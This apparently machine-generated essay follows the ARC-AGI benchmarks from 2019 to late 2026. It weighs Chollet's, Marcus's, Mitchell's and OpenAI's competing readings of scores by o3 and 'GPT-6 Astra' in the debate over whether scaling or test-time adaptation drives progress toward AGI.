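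### What Chollet kept and what he gave up

Before o3, Chollet and Knoop made a claim about language models in general. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* gives Knoop's version as "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." Their doubts were not unusual. In a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. (It isn't clear how many of them counted reasoning models, which were only months old, as a current approach.)

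o3 forced the biggest change. In a December 2024 statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that all intuitions about AI would need updating. He gave up the view that models of this family couldn't adapt to unfamiliar tasks. He kept the view that size alone would not have been enough, and wrote that nobody could have got o3's result by putting more computation into GPT-4. He also added a distinction between having some fluid intelligence and having a lot. On Bluesky in January 2025, he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. A system that failed it could hardly adapt at all, he wrote, but passing said "rather little" about how close a system was to human intelligence.

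During 2025 Chollet narrowed his criticism from language models to pretraining. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said in a talk that the era of just making models bigger was over. His evidence included GPT-4.5, a very large model without long reasoning, which did badly on ARC. He still favoured program synthesis, and The Decoder describes his proposed system as one that would assemble programs from a library of reusable pieces and add new pieces as it solved more problems. By the end of the year, Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." He had also come to see the rising ARC scores as a sign that the whole field was moving towards adaptation at test time, according to The Decoder.

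In 2026 he put more weight on the explanation that companies had tried to guess every possible task in advance. A forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes an interview in which he calls their preparation for ARC-AGI-2 "preemptive brute forcing". He expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense. After GPT-6 Astra's results in September, he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected, according to intenex and others who quoted him on Hacker News.

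| Date | Chollet's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A language model probably won't reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | o3 scored 87.5% six months later, after training on some of the public puzzles |
| December 2024 | o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released o3 scored 2.9% |
| February 2026 | Models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Astra scored 99.9% after seven months with a provider adapter, but no model had passed 81.2% on the standard harness by December |

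The February forecast may still prove accurate. He wrote in the same post that models did very poorly "with a minimal harness", and the standard harness is closer to that.

Chollet can explain rising ARC scores in two ways. He can credit adaptation, which supports his theory, or targeted training, which doesn't count against it. Both probably contributed. But low scores fit the theory too, so ARC results can't really test it unless he says beforehand how much adaptation and targeted training would each raise scores.

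### Does adaptation count as scaling?

The case that Chollet's original claim survives goes roughly like this:

1. The claim was about models that learn from text in pretraining and then answer with fixed parameters and little further computation.
2. Developers scaled up such models enormously between 2020 and early 2024, and the models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1.
3. The systems known to have beaten the average person on a grid test trained on the puzzle itself, searched for a program or reasoned at length before answering.
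4. All of these methods let a system work out something new about the puzzle in front of it, which is what Chollet had said was missing.
5. So larger pretraining runs did not solve the problem, and the ingredient he had asked for did.

The second step is solid. The fourth is supported by small networks that adapt to each puzzle, some of which do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without any pretraining on text. Chollet deserves less credit than he gets in the first step, because his June 2024 forecast made no exception for a language model that reasoned at length, although Patel had described roughly that possibility to him.

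Advocates of scaling can reply that nearly all the successful methods depended on large pretrained models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and got 71 per cent on a mathematics contest for strong school students. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a model with 32 billion parameters, it got 47 per cent. Chollet and colleagues say that a refinement loop needs a model that already has enough knowledge of the domain. Developers also scaled the new methods, by rewarding more chains of reasoning in training and sampling more answers afterwards.

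Advocates also cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that scale in this way. His main example of search was computer chess, where Deep Blue's success dismayed researchers who had tried to program in the way people understand the game. Chollet uses the same machine to show that skill isn't intelligence, but Sutton took it as evidence of which methods work. On Sutton's terms, a model that tries a thousand chains of reasoning on a puzzle is still scaling, because it is using computing power to search.

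Much of the ARC record fits the bitter lesson. Hand-written grid operations led the field for years, then lost to general language models, and Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made its game-playing agent worse. But the lesson is about which methods win in the long run. Unlike the scaling hypothesis, it doesn't imply that AI researchers already have all the ideas they need. Sutton himself told Patel in September 2025 that he doubted language models were the right path, because they learn from human text and not from their own experience. Chollet agrees that computation matters. In the talk that The Decoder covers, he said that falling computing costs had driven most of deep learning's breakthroughs in the 2010s.

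Sceptics and advocates still disagree about whether training models to reason was a fundamentally new idea. ARC Prize ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but only after those systems had succeeded. The researchers Patel quoted had called it a fairly easy step beforehand, which makes their judgment more convincing. But Chollet had also said beforehand that models needed to adapt to each new task. He seems to have been right that they lacked this ability, but to have underestimated how easily the large labs could add it to a language model.

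### Observations that would separate the two readings

| Observation | If adaptation matters most | If scale matters most | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large pretrained models get the same reasoning training and the same budget per puzzle | Similar scores on unfamiliar puzzles | Scores rise steadily with size | The larger model did much better in DeepSeek's mathematics tests |
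| Small networks trained from scratch get better methods but no text | They approach the best scores | They level off far below them | 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard for a network of 76 million parameters |
| A strong model has its long reasoning turned off | Its score collapses | It keeps most of its score | Astra kept nearly all of it on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Models face a new kind of task before companies can train on it | Scores near zero, then a quick rise | High scores on the first day | Scores near zero for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, then a quick rise |

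DeepSeek's comparison is weaker than it looks, because a larger model also knows more mathematics. Someone would have to repeat it on puzzles where extra knowledge helps little.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with a provider adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none". This is strong evidence against the view that long deliberation at test time explains the progress, since most of the ability must already have been in the trained model. But it is weak evidence about the role of adaptation, because Astra still saw what each action did and carried that record forward over dozens of turns.

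First-day scores on a new test are probably the best evidence available, because nobody needs a company's cooperation to collect them. So far they support Chollet's view, although the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were partly due to the standard harness. TNW reports that ARC Prize will now publish results from both harnesses side by side, which should make first-day scores on the next test easier to interpret.

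### Marcus and the symbols in Astra's notes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. These are explicit rules about what exists and what will happen next, like those a programmer or physicist might write. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems that combine such rules with neural networks. Before Astra, he told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns".

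ARC Prize's testers saw Astra write the rules of unfamiliar games in a symbolic shorthand. Marcus responded in a September 2026 post, "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". He called Astra impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product created and manipulated symbolic world models. The post's points appear in a thread started by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

He also described his view as very tentative. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he didn't think success on ARC proved general intelligence. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He complained, reasonably, that OpenAI had told outsiders little about how the system worked.

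Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the most direct public reply, which is that Marcus and other critics keep changing what would satisfy them. But Forrester, a consultancy, sets a low bar for AGI. Its first stage only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is an odd description of general intelligence. Marcus had also set a standard in advance. In December 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published ten tasks as the basis of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple, turn-based version of that ability, so Astra has made the task look a good deal closer. According to Marcus, no AI that he knew of had yet succeeded at any of the ten.

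A more substantive objection is that Astra's symbols came out of a neural network. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody attached a separate symbolic component. If training a network produces symbolic models when they are useful, developers don't need to build them in, and Marcus's practical advice is much less compelling. An older essay at Astral Codex Ten supports this reply by arguing that people don't have world models in any strict sense either. They have messy habits of thought that, when they work well, come close to a strict model.

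Marcus claims that solving unfamiliar problems reliably takes explicit symbols, and that scaling up neural networks won't supply them. Astra's notes are decent evidence for the first claim, though it would be better to know how much worse Astra plays without them. They are evidence against the second. Similarly, someone who does long division on paper is using symbols, but that doesn't show that the brain itself runs on symbols, and the person doesn't need a calculator built into the brain to do it.

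Case and Danger take a milder position. They favour combining language models with symbolic AI over returning to purely symbolic AI, because they think a hybrid would be cheaper to run and easier to inspect. They also suggest ways for language models to turn themselves into such a hybrid. Their argument would hold even if scaling alone could produce general intelligence.

### Mitchell on how a model gets the answer

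Melanie Mitchell cares more about how a model reached its score than about the score itself. After o3's result in 2024, she objected that solving the puzzles with brute computation defeated the purpose of the test. Abstraction is valuable because it lets someone handle a new situation with little effort, but o3's computation cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

Cheaper models have since weakened that objection. Her group's later work on shortcuts raised a more lasting one, because the models it tested often reached correct answers by rules that the designers never intended. Chollet can build a harder test when models pass the old one, but no score on a harder test would answer Mitchell's objection. She would want evidence that the models use the rules people would use and that those rules still work when the puzzle changes. Researchers could check this for the 2026 models fairly easily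 by repeating the study.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drew a much bolder conclusion. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. He thought it was reasonable for people to call Astra the first AGI if they wanted to.

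To support his claim, he pointed to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and moving between web pages, and relied less on ARC. He also announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", and people widely shared the 99.9 per cent score along with his claim.

The foundation declined to support it. Information Age quotes its statement that Astra is "meaningful progress" towards generalization but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". One reason, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, is that the games have a small set of actions and a definite way to win, unlike most work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence but leaves out many other parts of general intelligence. He was confident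 that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence for that, because playing small games without instructions isn't economically valuable work. TNW reports that at launch Astra scored the same as the model it replaced on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It did better on long pieces of knowledge work and worse, by a similar amount, on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. A model can evidently become far better at ARC-AGI-3 without becoming much better at other tasks. That fits Walsh's view, though one company's index doesn't cover the whole economy.

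Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, attached less importance to the label. He had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term, but thought OpenAI still had a financial reason to announce it, because the company was raising money and preparing to sell shares.

### Has the target moved?

Critics of ARC object that its designers release a test AI can't do, say the failures show what AI lacks, and then release another test once companies beat it. Before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, a poster in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that models would score highly, Chollet would say that the companies had gamed the test, and he would release ARC-AGI-4. Most of that came true within months, although the foundation described Astra's result as progress rather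 than gaming.

In the 2019 paper, Chollet already called ARC a work in progress, listed its weaknesses and promised to refine it. ARC Prize now says that its aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that "our benchmarks must advance" as AI does. In his report on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Until the series reaches that end point, one should expect a new test after each success.

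The charge is stronger when applied to what a pass was supposed to mean. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence, each from a handful of demonstrations. In 2024 the organizers presented the test as a barrier that scale couldn't cross, and Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* described Knoop's interest in the new ideas that solving it would require. A few weeks after o3 passed, Chollet said that a pass meant rather little. He lowered the value of success after someone had succeeded, though he could fairly point out that he had never equated ARC with AGI. People who had taken ARC as a barrier to scaling have good reason to feel misled.

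Measuring a residual gap also creates a selection effect. If designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, AI will score badly at release, regardless of how fast it is improving. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Greg Kamradt said that it puts a spotlight on such gaps (quoted in Willison 2025). A test of only the remaining gaps doesn't measure how many have closed, or how large the remaining ones are compared with everything else a person can do.

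The time each test lasted is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, from 2019 until o3. A model passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months, and Astra did so on ARC-AGI-3, with an adapter, in less than six. Lasting gaps between human and AI ability are getting harder to find, as we would expect under Chollet's rule if AI were approaching human ability. But companies have also become quicker at preparing for each new format, so the trend may partly reflect that preparation.

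### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, targets what Faisal reports as an "invention gap". Its tasks require creating new ideas, not just applying known ones.

The organizers think mathematical results from 2026 showed that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Their examples are OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They believe such proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. In their view, AI still can't come up with the concepts needed to state a problem.

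Advocates of scaling will probably find that distinction too convenient. When known ideas have failed to settle a famous conjecture for a century, mathematicians usually say it needs new ones, and the Riemann hypothesis was a standard example. The word "exhaustively" is also doubtful, because no computer could try every possible proof. As with o3 and the grid puzzles, success depends on making good choices about what to try, and it isn't obvious how that differs from having ideas.

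The designers also have to decide who an idea should be new to. If it only has to be new to the solver, a model trained on most of what people have written is at a disadvantage, because so little is new to it. If it has to be new to everyone, most people would fail, whereas the main attraction of the earlier tests was that ordinary people could pass them with a few minutes' thought. A game might solve this by requiring a small invention, such as a tool or a notation that nothing on the screen suggests.

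If Chollet is right, models should do badly on ARC-AGI-4 at first and improve once companies learn which kinds of invention score well. Marcus expects models to struggle with open-ended tasks in general, and invention is very open-ended. Case and Danger, who describe the fourth test as one of open-ended innovation, have sketched how their symbolic solver might attempt it. A version of the solver already rediscovers differential equations from small amounts of noisy data. If the recent trend continues, a model should saturate the test before the end of 2027. Saturation by then would not show which camp is right, because both expect scores to rise. A high score in the first week, however, would be very hard for Chollet to explain.
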